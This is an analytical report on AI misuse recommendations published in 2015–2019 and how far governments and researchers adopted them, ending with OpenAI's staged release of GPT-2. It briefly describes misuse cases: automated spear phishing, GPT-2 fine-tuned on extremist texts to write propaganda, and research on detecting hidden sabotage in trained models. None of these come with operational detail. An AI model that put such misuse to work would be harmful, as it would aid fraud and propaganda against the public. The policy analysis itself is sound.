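# What became of the AI misuse recommendations of 2015–2019

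## The reports of 2015–2019 and what they asked for

Between 2015 and 2019, academics, campaigners, companies and government advisers published the first reports on how people could use artificial intelligence to do deliberate harm, and what others should do about it. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves at a task by working through data, was advancing quickly. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) reported that in about five years the best image-recognition systems had gone from correctly labelling about 70% of a standard set of pictures to 98%, compared with 95% for humans. Other programs could already generate faces of people who do not exist. In late 2017 internet users began pasting other people's faces into pornographic videos, and the word "deepfake" came into use.

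### Misuse and dual use

Misuse of AI is the use of an AI system by someone who intends to harm a person, a group or society. Two imaginary cleaning robots show how misuse differs from an accident. The first appears in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which borrows it from a research paper on AI safety. This robot experiments with ways of mopping and might accidentally push a wet mop into an electrical outlet. In the second example, from Brundage and colleagues, an assassin buys the same model of robot that a ministry uses, hides a bomb in it and has it follow the ministry's own robots into the building. It sweeps floors and picks up litter until it recognises the finance minister, then drives up to her and explodes.

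Bias can also arise without anyone intending harm. One of the council's examples is a photo-captioning program that labeled some pictures of dark-skinned faces "gorilla", to the dismay of developers whose tests had shown good results overall. More testing, with closer attention to faces, might have caught that error, but it would not have stopped the assassin, whose robot worked as its owner wished. Misuse therefore needs its own remedies, which have to affect who can get hold of a system, what they can do with it and whether anybody notices.

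Terminology varied at the time. Brundage and colleagues preferred "malicious use", which they defined loosely as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They once described algorithmic bias as an "unintentional" form of misuse.

A technology or research result is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends or, in a narrower sense, both civilian and military ones. In August 2016, for example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Each competing system could find and exploit security holes in its opponents' software while patching its own, according to the Center for New American Security's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018). Attackers and defenders can both use this kind of search. DARPA then released all the code the systems had produced in the final so that others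 could learn from it. Brundage and colleagues doubted that AI researchers could simply avoid dual-use work, since so many of the tasks worth automating have both beneficial and harmful uses.

### Who wrote the reports, and for whom

The first, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), was four paragraphs long. Researchers announced it on 28 July 2015 at the opening of an international AI conference. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, hosted the letter and collected the signatures. The signatories wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets with no human in the decision. Their case was partly about an arms race between states and partly about misuse. They argued that because such weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap, reach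 the black market and end up with terrorists, dictators and warlords. In an early tally, the Future of Life Institute (2015) counted 20,171 names, 2,981 of them AI and robotics researchers. The letter has no addressee, and its signatories did not say which government or international body should bring about the ban.

The Obama White House published its own report on AI on 12 October 2016. A subcommittee of officials from across the federal government, including the intelligence agencies, had prepared it after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. Wright and Hager (2016), in *White House OSTP Report*, counted 23 recommendations. Misuse is a small part of them, and the report gives far more space to fairness, safety engineering, research funding and the workforce. The recommendation closest to the subject is number 22, that agencies should plan for the effects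 of AI on cybersecurity, and of cybersecurity on AI, and should consult colleagues on keeping AI systems "resilient to intelligent adversaries". On weapons, the National Science and Technology Council declined to adopt the campaigners' term "meaningful human control", which it called undefined. It held to the existing American position that every weapon, autonomous or not, must comply with international humanitarian law.

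In July 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan completed *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study written at Harvard's Belfer Center for the director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They wrote with that reader in mind, addressing most of their eleven recommendations to named parts of the US government.

*The MADCOM Future* (Chessen, 2017) appeared two months later, published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Matt Chessen was a serving US diplomat, and "MADCOM" was his term for machine-driven communication tools that use AI to spread propaganda, such as swarms of chatbots that tailor messages to each reader's fears. He sorted his advice by recipient. Congress should authorise the Department of Homeland Security to protect the public from foreign online propaganda, amend the Privacy Act so that agencies could analyse such campaigns, and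 pass a particular bill as two senators had first drafted it. He also listed recommendations for the State Department, the Pentagon, technology companies, universities and individual citizens. He wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to build their own unattributed propaganda machines as a deterrent.

Other groups treated misuse as a side issue. The AI Now Institute at New York University published yearly reports from 2016 for governments and companies. They were mostly about bias and accountability, and covered misuse mainly in discussing face recognition and surveillance. In April 2018 a select committee of the House of Lords, the second chamber of the British parliament, reported on AI in the United Kingdom. According to a law firm's summary, Bird & Bird's *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, the committee strongly emphasized ethics in its 181-page report and saw no need for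 a dedicated AI regulator. It made one specific request about misuse, that universities and research councils fund AI research only if applicants explained how others might misuse it and how they would prevent that.

A small, separate literature on deepfakes began in 2018. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron examined what courts, legislatures and platforms could do about forged video, and WITNESS, a group that helps people film human-rights abuses, brought technologists and journalists together to look for practical defences. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, guessed in July 2018 that forged audio and video would probably fool untrained viewers and listeners in less than five years.

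Some people worked on more than one of these reports. Allen also co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, as did Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, and both gave the Center for a New American Security as their affiliation. When two of these reports make the same proposal, it may therefore reflect a single opinion.

### The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence

The report of February 2018 was the first attempt to cover the whole subject. It began with a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it under Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. On the first day, specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics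 gave background talks, and the participants then split up to discuss possible attacks and defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable. The organisers wrote a draft from the notes and their own research, and sent it to everyone who had attended and some people who had not.

The report came out a year later with 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to Cussins (2018) in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*. Three of them worked at OpenAI, then a young research laboratory. The published list of workshop participants has 36 names, including people from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft Research. None had a government affiliation, although the authors wanted action from legislators, civil servants and regulators as well as from their own colleagues.

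Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, by early 2023. They left out mass unemployment, accidents, and races between rival developers who mean no harm. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more common, allow some new ones, and make attacks in general better targeted and harder to attribute.

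*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) uses spear phishing, a fraudulent message written for one victim, as its standard example. Spear phishing works better than ordinary phishing, but somebody has to research the victim and write the message, so criminals could not do it in bulk. A program that did both jobs would remove the trade-off between scale and quality. The report divides the subject into three domains, and spear phishing belongs to the first, digital security. The second, physical security, covers attacks with drones, swarms and other machines, including attacks that make self-driving cars crash. The third, political security, covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and forged video. In this domain the report expresses most concern about authoritarian states, but also some about honest public debate in democracies.

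The four high-level recommendations are broad. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers and avoid measures that hold research back unless the benefits are worth it. Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they work on, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application. The field should adopt good practices from disciplines with more experience of dual use, especially computer security. More kinds of people should join the discussion.

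The first two of these recommendations responded to a worry that participants had raised at the workshop. Policymakers who do not understand the technology write bad rules, and researchers who fear bad rules and being associated with crime avoid policymakers, who therefore never learn about the technology. This diagnosis is persuasive, but the recommendations are easy to satisfy, since a ministry that had met informally with a few engineers could say that it was collaborating with technical researchers.

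### Questions and instructions

The concrete measures come after the recommendations, under four "priority areas for further research": learning from the cybersecurity community, exploring different models of openness, promoting a culture of responsibility, and developing technological and policy solutions. Of the eighteen items in these areas, seventeen are phrased as questions. Examples include whether some kinds of AI result should go through a risk assessment before publication, whether companies could let customers use a model on the company's computers without handing it over, whether chips could have features that prevent copying or make audits easier, and when it would be feasible to monitor hardware, talent, code and data. The remaining item states that AI developers should prioritize red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. An appendix of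 about twenty pages adds further questions on most of the seventeen.

The report described itself as exploratory and deliberately pointed to areas worth investigating rather than making highly specific proposals "that may not be viable". It was especially careful about openness, since free publication had served machine learning well, and it raised the possibility that risk assessments before publication might be premature. Cussins also read the recommendations as drawing attention to matters that needed more work. OpenAI's own summary went slightly further, describing pre-publication assessment and selective sharing as "potential solutions" and the habits of the security community as practices that AI researchers should consider adopting.

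When Brundage and colleagues took a firmer line, it was sometimes to give a warning. They thought export controls on AI might be "a path we should avoid, or at least take very cautiously". Governments had once tried to restrict encryption software in this way, with poor results. Five months earlier, Chessen had suggested that the State Department look into such controls for certain AI tools under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of dual-use goods.

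Two passages about machines that deceive people show the difference that phrasing makes. Allen and Chan wrote that two US agencies should explore technical options for countering AI-enabled forgery: the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards, and the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence. Brundage and colleagues asked whether non-human systems should be required to identify themselves when they deal with people online or by telephone. They called this a "Blade Runner law", after the film about androids who pass for human.

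Allen and Chan's instruction is modest, since the agencies only have to explore options, not find one. But an official at either agency could tell that it was meant for them, and anyone can check later whether the agencies did the work. The Blade Runner question isn't addressed to anyone in particular, and a parliament could answer it either by passing a disclosure law or by debating one and rejecting it. If such a law does appear, its supporters can fairly say that Brundage and colleagues raised the idea early. It is much harder to say that anyone took their advice, because they asked the question without recommending an answer.

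It can be just as hard to tell who is supposed to act on a demand. The signatories of 2015 knew what they wanted but left open who should do it. For each of the main measures, the table therefore shows the form its proposers gave it and the people or bodies they had in mind.

| Measure | Who proposed it | To whom | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of a result before publishing it | Brundage and colleagues | AI researchers | Question |
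| Fund only researchers who explain how others might misuse their work | House of Lords committee | Universities and research councils | Request |
| Let users run a model without giving it to them | Brundage and colleagues | AI companies, by implication | Question |
| Red teaming | Brundage and colleagues | AI developers | Request |
| Confidential reporting of AI vulnerabilities; protection for whistleblowers | Brundage and colleagues | Nobody named | Question |
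| Monitor computing hardware; build security features into AI chips | Brundage and colleagues | Nobody named | Question |
| Examine export controls on AI tools | Chessen | US State Department | Request |
| Develop defences against forged images, sound and video | Allen and Chan; Chessen | Two US agencies; technology companies | Request |
| Make bots identify themselves | Brundage and colleagues | Lawmakers, by implication | Question |
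| Ban offensive autonomous weapons | Signatories of the Future of Life Institute letter | Nobody named | Demand |
| Halt face recognition in sensitive settings | AI Now Institute, 2019 | Governments and businesses | Demand |

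## How to tell whether a recommendation was adopted

It helps to define the possible verdicts before checking what became of a recommendation, and four cover nearly every case. A recommendation is *adopted* if its addressee, or another body with the power to do so, did substantially what was recommended and the measure is still in force. It is *partly adopted* if somebody carried it out in a weaker form or only in a few places, or carried it out and later withdrew it. It is *not adopted* if it still makes sense but nobody has carried it out. It is *overtaken* if the technology, its users or the threat has changed so much that the advice no longer fits the problem. In 2018, viewers could often recognise a forged video because the face hardly blinked, but advice to watch for blinking would now be overtaken because faces in later forgeries blink normally.

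Every verdict needs a date, and the verdicts here are as of late 2026. "Still in force" applies only to rules, programmes and institutions, because a study or a consultation is a single task that stays done once it is finished.

The four verdicts don't cover why a measure came about or whether it worked. Influence is evidence that a report contributed to the adoption, such as officials citing it, a law using its wording, or its authors taking jobs where they could carry it out. Effect is whether the measure reduced the harm. For example, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to work out a strategy against cyberattacks, recommended in March 2020 that the White House have a national cyber director. Congress created the post within a year, so the recommendation was adopted. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, credits the commission's suggestions with the creation of the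 office, which is evidence of influence. The effect is more doubtful. Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, describe an office that is good at bringing agencies together but cannot make them follow its decisions or move their cybersecurity money.

### Hard cases

Some recommendations, such as Brundage and colleagues' call for policymakers to "collaborate closely" with technical researchers, are so loose that almost anything satisfies them. A useful test is to describe in advance what refusing the recommendation would look like. If nobody can, calling it "adopted" is uninformative, and anyone counting adoptions should leave it out, or at least show the total with and without it.

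A precise instruction does not always work better, because an agency can comply only on paper. A 2019 executive order required US agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, looked for plans from the 41 agencies that the order probably covered and found five. The Department of Energy's plan had the word "None" in every section of the template. The Department of Health and Human Services used the same template to list 11 statutes that let it regulate AI and four regulatory actions it intended to take. Only the second plan could have changed anything, but that is a difference in effect. Both departments did what the order required, so it would be a mistake to record Energy's response as a refusal.

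Governments often make rules in this field and then revoke them, partly because so much American AI policy rests on executive orders and memoranda, which the next president can cancel. In 2024 a White House memorandum required federal agencies to notify people when AI had been used in decisions about them, to let them opt out, and to provide human review and a way to appeal. Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) assessed how far agencies were complying with that memorandum and the executive order behind it. Three months after that report, a new administration replaced the memorandum. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the replacement kept appeals, human oversight and an older duty to list the AI systems in use, but dropped notice and opt-out.

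A 2018 recommendation for notice would have counted as adopted in 2024 but not in 2026. "Partly adopted" is the fairest verdict, since "not adopted" would hide that a government had once accepted the idea and written it down. The count also depends on whether the memorandum is treated as a single package, which gives one partial adoption, or split into its separate duties, which gives several adoptions and two withdrawals.

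Gaikwad and colleagues also distinguish between a duty that binds an agency and a right that a person can enforce. North Carolina's guidelines direct state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but expressly create no enforceable right. A recommendation that agencies notify people has therefore been adopted in North Carolina, but a recommendation that people be able to insist on notification has not.

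Governments also adopt measures for reasons unrelated to the report that recommended them. Allen and Chan's study of July 2017 recommended that DARPA fund safety technology for AI. In August, DARPA invited bids for Assured Autonomy, a programme on guaranteeing the safety of machines that learn. An agency does not design a research programme in a month, so its staff must have begun before they could have read the finished study. The recommendation still counts as adopted, because DARPA did what it called for. But checking the dates is the easiest test of influence, and here they indicate that the finished study did not prompt the programme.

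A call for further study should count as adopted if somebody did the study, whatever its conclusion. If the State Department had examined whether to seek a treaty on some military use of AI and decided against it, the department would still have followed a recommendation to study the question. For the questions that make up most of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, it is more useful to score the measure that each question describes, such as a law requiring bots to identify themselves. "Adopted" then means only that the measure exists.

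The last difficulty is secrecy, which may be the largest one for military and intelligence agencies. An agency can hold wargames for years without publishing anything about them. A verdict based on public evidence will therefore sometimes understate adoption, however adoption is defined.

### Allen and Chan's eleven recommendations

Allen and Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* suits a full trial of the scale because its recommendations are short and numbered, and most have a named recipient. Only some concern misuse in the narrow sense, and the rest are about keeping the United States ahead in military technology. Scoring all of them avoids selecting only the successes.

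| Request | Addressee | Done by late 2026 | Verdict | Signs of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold wargames on AI to identify disruptive military innovations | Pentagon | Exercises since 2020 in which commanders try out AI tools | Partly adopted | Press attention only |
| 2. Fund varied, long-term strategic analysis of AI | Pentagon | Congress created a national commission on AI and security in 2018; the Pentagon pays for other outside studies | Adopted | The official who commissioned Allen and Chan sat on the commission |
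| 3. Give priority to research that brings lasting advantages and reduces key risks | Pentagon | A military AI strategy in 2018; an executive order in 2019 making AI a research priority | Adopted, though hard to refuse | None known |
| 4. Invest heavily in "counter-AI", for attack and defence | Defence and intelligence agencies | Defensive research programmes from 2019; an AI security centre at the National Security Agency from 2023 | Partly adopted | None known |
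| 5. Increase funding for basic AI research at four agencies | Congress and the White House, by implication | A DARPA campaign of about $2 billion from 2018; national research institutes from 2020 | Adopted | None known |
| 6. Issue a public request for information on dual-use AI | Pentagon | No Pentagon request of this kind is publicly known | Not adopted | None |
| 7. Give In-Q-Tel more resources to work with AI companies | Congress and the intelligence agencies, by implication | Most of the visible new money went to a similar Pentagon office | Partly adopted | None known |
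| 8. Study which uses of AI to restrict by treaty | National Security Council, Pentagon, State Department | No joint study published; a voluntary declaration on military AI in 2023 | Partly adopted | None known |
| 9. Set up dedicated AI-safety organisations | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Teams for "responsible AI" and AI security, but no separate safety body | Partly adopted | Allen later worked at the Pentagon's AI centre |
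| 10. Fund research on fail-safe and safety technology | DARPA | Assured Autonomy from 2017, then further programmes | Adopted | None; the timing counts against it |
| 11. Explore technical options against AI-enabled forgery | National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency | Both agencies published technical guidance on forged media | Adopted | None known |

Several of these verdicts are debatable. The best-known exercises that might count as the recommended wargames are the Global Information Dominance Experiments, in which American commanders test software that combines data from many sensors and suggests responses. These exercises are mainly about using AI, whereas Allen and Chan wanted games that looked for ways AI might upset existing military plans. The Pentagon may well have held some of those in secret.

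"Counter-AI" means techniques for defeating an opponent's AI and protecting one's own. The defensive work has a public record. In 2019 DARPA started a programme to make image-recognition and similar systems harder to fool, and IARPA started one to detect hidden sabotage in trained models. Nobody outside the government can check the offensive work. Allen and Chan also did not say how much money "heavily" meant, so even full accounts might not show whether the recommendation was adopted.

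Funding for basic research is easier to trace. The 2019 executive order required research agencies to prioritize AI in their budgets and report their AI spending. Lawrence and colleagues counted this among the minority of federal AI requirements they could confirm, citing the yearly budget supplements and a public spending dashboard. The four agencies Allen and Chan named were DARPA, IARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation. Increases at DARPA and the foundation are fairly clear, though some of DARPA's $2 billion paid for applied work. Increases at the other two are harder to separate from their general budgets.

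Allen and Chan asked for money for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that the intelligence agencies fund to get early access to commercial technology. In-Q-Tel has continued to back AI companies, but it is unclear how much of its public money was meant for AI. Meanwhile, Congress raised the yearly budget of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that also buys from technology start-ups, to nearly $1 billion in 2024. If the recommendation's purpose was closer contact between the security agencies and Silicon Valley, that increase served it. A stricter judge could still mark the recommendation "not adopted" because the increase did not go to In-Q-Tel.

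The request for information on dual use also has a near match. In February 2024, a Commerce Department agency asked the public about the risks and benefits of "dual-use" AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The agency was considering whether to restrict the release of these models, which were a new kind of product. Allen and Chan had wanted the Pentagon to find out in 2017 which capabilities of commercial AI mattered for security. Their request would have taken little effort, but as far as the public record shows, it is the only one of the eleven recommendations that nobody carried out.

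The recommendation to create AI safety organisations is hard to assess because some government bodies do related work. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center protects AI systems against theft and attack, and the Pentagon's responsible-AI staff write principles and testing guidance. Both do some of the work that Allen and Chan had in mind, but neither is devoted to preventing AI accidents. The US government founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 but placed it in the Commerce Department, away from the military systems that worried Allen and Chan.

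The adoption rate depends heavily on how partial adoption is counted. Of the eleven recommendations, five were adopted, five were partly adopted and one was not adopted. A strict reading counts only full adoption and gives 5 of 11, or 45%. A lenient reading includes the partial cases and gives 10 of 11, or 91%. With only eleven items, changing one verdict can move either figure by nine percentage points.

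An even stricter count leaves out the third request, which is almost impossible to refuse, and the three requests for only analysis, study or exploration (numbers 2, 8 and 11). That leaves seven requests for money, an organisation or some other definite action. Two of them (29%), on basic research and on DARPA's safety work, are fully adopted. More than half of the strict score therefore comes from requests that required little of the government. Someone summarising the study could accurately report either 91% or 29%, and might choose the figure to suit a funder or a sceptic.

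There is much less evidence of influence than either score suggests. The study got some attention when it came out. Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change* (2017) reported its call for wargames and covered a question-and-answer session that Allen held on Reddit. But press coverage shows only that people could have heard of the advice.

The more interesting evidence of influence is in people's later careers. Allen and Chan wrote their study for Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, and the *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) lists him as a member. By March 2020 the commission was sending Congress proposals with a funding table and draft legal text attached (NSCAI, *First Quarter Recommendations*, 2020). Allen later became director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's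 Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Both men were in a position to carry the study's ideas into government, but their appointments don't show whether they did so or were just hired for views that many people in Washington already shared. Influence is therefore possible for two of the eleven and undocumented for the rest.

### Rates from other commissions and committees

The 45% figure can be compared with similar counts of other bodies' recommendations. Of those bodies, the Solarium Commission is the closest in subject. Ma and Montgomery judged that by October 2025 the government had fully implemented about 35% of the commission's original 82 recommendations. Another 34% were "nearing implementation" and 17% "on track".

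These grades are more generous than their names may suggest. A recommendation counts as implemented once Congress has passed it into law, the president has issued an order or someone has taken "other definitive action". "Nearing implementation" covers both measures that are partly in place and bills that have a clear path to approval. "On track" can mean that someone is considering a bill. On the scale used for Allen and Chan, a pending bill is not adopted, however good its prospects, so part of the "nearing implementation" group and probably most of the "on track" group would count as not adopted.

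Here too, a strict count gives a different result from a lenient one. The *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) highlighted a figure of about 80%, which combines the 48% of recommendations then implemented with the 32% nearing implementation. The 2025 edition also gives a total for all 116 recommendations, including those from later papers. Its text puts "more than three-quarters" of them in the top two grades, but its chart shows 42 implemented and 37 nearing implementation, or 68%.

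The yearly figures are probably more instructive than any single one. The share of recommendations fully implemented rose from 22% in 2021 to 30%, 40% and 48% in the following years, then fell to 35% in 2025, a drop from 39 recommendations to 29. One loss was a centre that pooled intelligence about cyber threats, which the Biden administration had re-established and which the director of national intelligence announced in August 2025 would close. A count that ended in 2024 would have suggested steady progress. For the reports of 2015–2019, there has been more time both to adopt the recommendations and to reverse their adoption.

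Lawrence and colleagues instead studied whether the US government obeys its own rules on AI. They went through two executive orders and one act of Congress for every instruction that an agency "shall" do something, which gave them 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had complied, and resolved ambiguous cases in the agencies' favour. Other writers usually quote their main result, that they could verify compliance with "fewer than 40 percent" of the requirements.

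That figure is approximate because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The body of the paper lists 11 requirements as implemented ("roughly 27 percent"), seven as not implemented and 26 as impossible to confirm. Those add up to 44, not 45, and 11 of 45 is 24%. Twelve implemented requirements would fit both the total and the percentage, so the 11 is probably an error. The summary table is also wrong, apparently because the headings for "implemented" and "not implemented" were swapped. The best reading is that about a quarter of the requirements could be confirmed as implemented.

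The rate depends heavily on how the 26 requirements with unknown outcomes are counted. It would be about 84% if agencies had met all of them without public record, and it is 63% among the 19 requirements with a known outcome. The study is good evidence that the public could not see most of these rules being followed, but weaker evidence about how many agencies broke them. The requirements were binding instructions from a president or Congress to officials under their authority. An outside report has no such authority, so it would be surprising if advice from academics did better on the same test.

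Older studies cover parliamentary committees. Caygill, who writes on the British parliament, cites a 1993 study by Hawes which found that the government accepted 60% of recommendations from committees dealing with environmental policy. Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London later examined seven House of Commons committees over the period 1997–2010 and found that governments accepted about 40% of recommendations and implemented a similar share.

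In these studies, "accepted" means that ministers said in their written reply that they accepted the recommendation. British governments are expected to answer each committee report, normally within two months, so researchers have a record of these replies. A minister can accept a recommendation because the department was already planning the measure, or reject one and quietly adopt it years later. Caygill notes that several scholars had warned as early as 1985 against treating acceptance as a measure of impact. Hawes also concluded that committees' influence was not always direct or visible and could take a long time to have an effect.

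Comparing Allen and Chan's 45% with the Solarium Commission's 35%, or with the House of Commons figure, which is a little under 45%, would be worthless. The Solarium Commission had members of Congress among its commissioners and wrote its proposals as draft legislation. Its successor project both counts how many recommendations were adopted and campaigns for them, so it has reasons to show progress and to complain. Commons committees get a written answer from the people they criticise, but nobody had to answer Allen and Chan. Their score also depends on one set of judgments about eleven items, four of which are very easy to satisfy. The periods differ too, from just under two years for some of the federal requirements to nine years for Allen and Chan.

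A single adoption rate for all the reports of 2015–2019 would be even harder to defend, because there is no obvious total number of recommendations to divide by. Counting only the four broad recommendations of Brundage and colleagues would give a nearly perfect rate, since nearly all governments have talked to researchers. If their seventeen questions are counted too, the rate depends on how one scores a question whose right answer may have been no.

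## Asking researchers to withhold results and state harms

AI researchers can act against misuse without waiting for a government, because they decide what to publish. Brundage and colleagues asked whether some results should first go through a risk assessment, in which researchers would consider what would follow if a capability became widely available, then decide whether to publish and in how much detail. Computer-security researchers already did something similar. When they found a hole in a program, they often published proof that it existed, but no finished tool for exploiting it.

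The assessment can have more than two outcomes because researchers can publish a result in more or less detail. The report's scale runs from a vague description of what a program achieved, through pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps that a computer cannot run), to the source code, the trained model and tutorials. Reproducing a result from a vague description takes a lot of skill and computing power, while almost anyone can run a trained model with a tutorial. Many groups already stopped partway, for example by publishing code without the settings that made it work well. Publishing less detail makes misuse harder, but it also makes it harder for honest researchers to check the result or build on it.

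Brundage and colleagues thought some capabilities might be too risky to publish in full, including imitating a particular person's voice, which a company called Lyrebird was preparing to sell as a service. Criminals could use voice imitation for automated fraud, although open access might benefit security testers.

Brundage and colleagues proposed assessments in only a few fields, such as digital security. They also warned that concerns about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for secrecy aimed at staying ahead of competitors. To guard against this, they wanted anyone who withheld a result to publicly explain why, so that outsiders could judge the reasons.

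### The staged release of GPT-2

The first well-known trial came a year later. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* described GPT-2, a program the company had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for several paragraphs. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, the results were reasonable about half the time, though it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or fakes, and automate spam and phishing. The company therefore published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

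The company called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do about such systems.

In May OpenAI replaced its refusal to publish GPT-2 in full with a plan it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions and watch for misuse between releases. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and the largest GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion.

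| Date in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | Who had a full-sized model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI; selected partners; private replicators |
| August | 774 million | The same, and anyone who downloaded a copy made at Brown University |
| November | 1.5 billion | Anyone |

(OpenAI's early announcements give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, but the models are the same.)

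Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions of GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed its output. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had chosen which GPT-2 samples to show. In a later survey, which OpenAI reported in November, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI became more willing to publish the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, which was already public.

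Researchers on extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and showed that it could then write propaganda for each ideology. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect GPT-2's output, and others at the University of Oregon looked for bias. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's texts, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. People write most of the text that a detector would check on a large platform, so even a small error rate would produce more false alarms than moderators could handle.

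*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the exercise, reported discussion of misuse on public forums but no direct misuse. The people discussing it seemed to have little technical understanding, and their interest had faded by May. This is weak evidence about better-organised groups, which would not plan an operation on a public forum. The company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

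By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a similar one with 8.3 billion parameters. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language models had made a full-sized copy. They adapted code from a similar model and used about $50,000 worth of computing time, which Google provided. They published the copy because they thought many others could do the same and researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text.

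Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, had also announced a copy of GPT-2 and said he would publish it in defiance of OpenAI's policy, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. He had less to withhold than it first seemed, though people often cite his decision as a success for voluntary restraint. In *Addendum*, a short follow-up post, he compared the two models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. On one standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy 109.47. He thought his model was probably less dangerous than the smallest version OpenAI had already published. He still kept it private, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because releasing it would undermine his message. A year later he helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and published open models in the style of GPT-2's successor.

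The lack of misuse is more likely due to GPT-2's limited usefulness at the time than to the delay. Criminals and propagandists would have had to generate several samples to get a good one, and could often have written the text themselves. The Brown copy performed about as well as GPT-2 on most tests, and anybody could download it for more than two months before OpenAI published the original, but no wave of abuse followed.

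### Hype or caution

Many machine-learning researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised the objections from academic specialists in language processing within a day of the announcement. They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it for publicity, and some joked that the company should call itself "ClosedAI".

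A more substantial complaint was that nobody could verify OpenAI's results without the model. The two students at Brown tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers about the model and its evaluation, without success. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes one of them, Vanya Cohen, who argued that withholding the model put defenders at a disadvantage because it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

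Policy specialists were much more favourable. Looking back at 2019, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described their reaction as largely positive. They valued the practice, even though this particular model was not especially risky. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director and a co-author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if there were none, somebody had to create them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, took a position between the two camps, arguing that staged release achieved little for a model that was so easy to copy but set a precedent for later ones.

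The two sides were partly answering different questions. The critics were mostly right about GPT-2, which other people soon reproduced and which did no visible harm, but that does not settle whether withholding results is a worthwhile practice. Rehearsing it with a harmless model requires little sacrifice, but gives little evidence of whether anyone would withhold a valuable model when a competitor was about to publish.

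OpenAI later sided with its critics, at least in part. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". It attributed this caution to its earlier belief that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at nearly all mental tasks, would arrive in a sudden leap. A company that expects such a leap has to practise on weak systems beforehand. OpenAI now preferred "iterative deployment", releasing a system and learning from how people use it.

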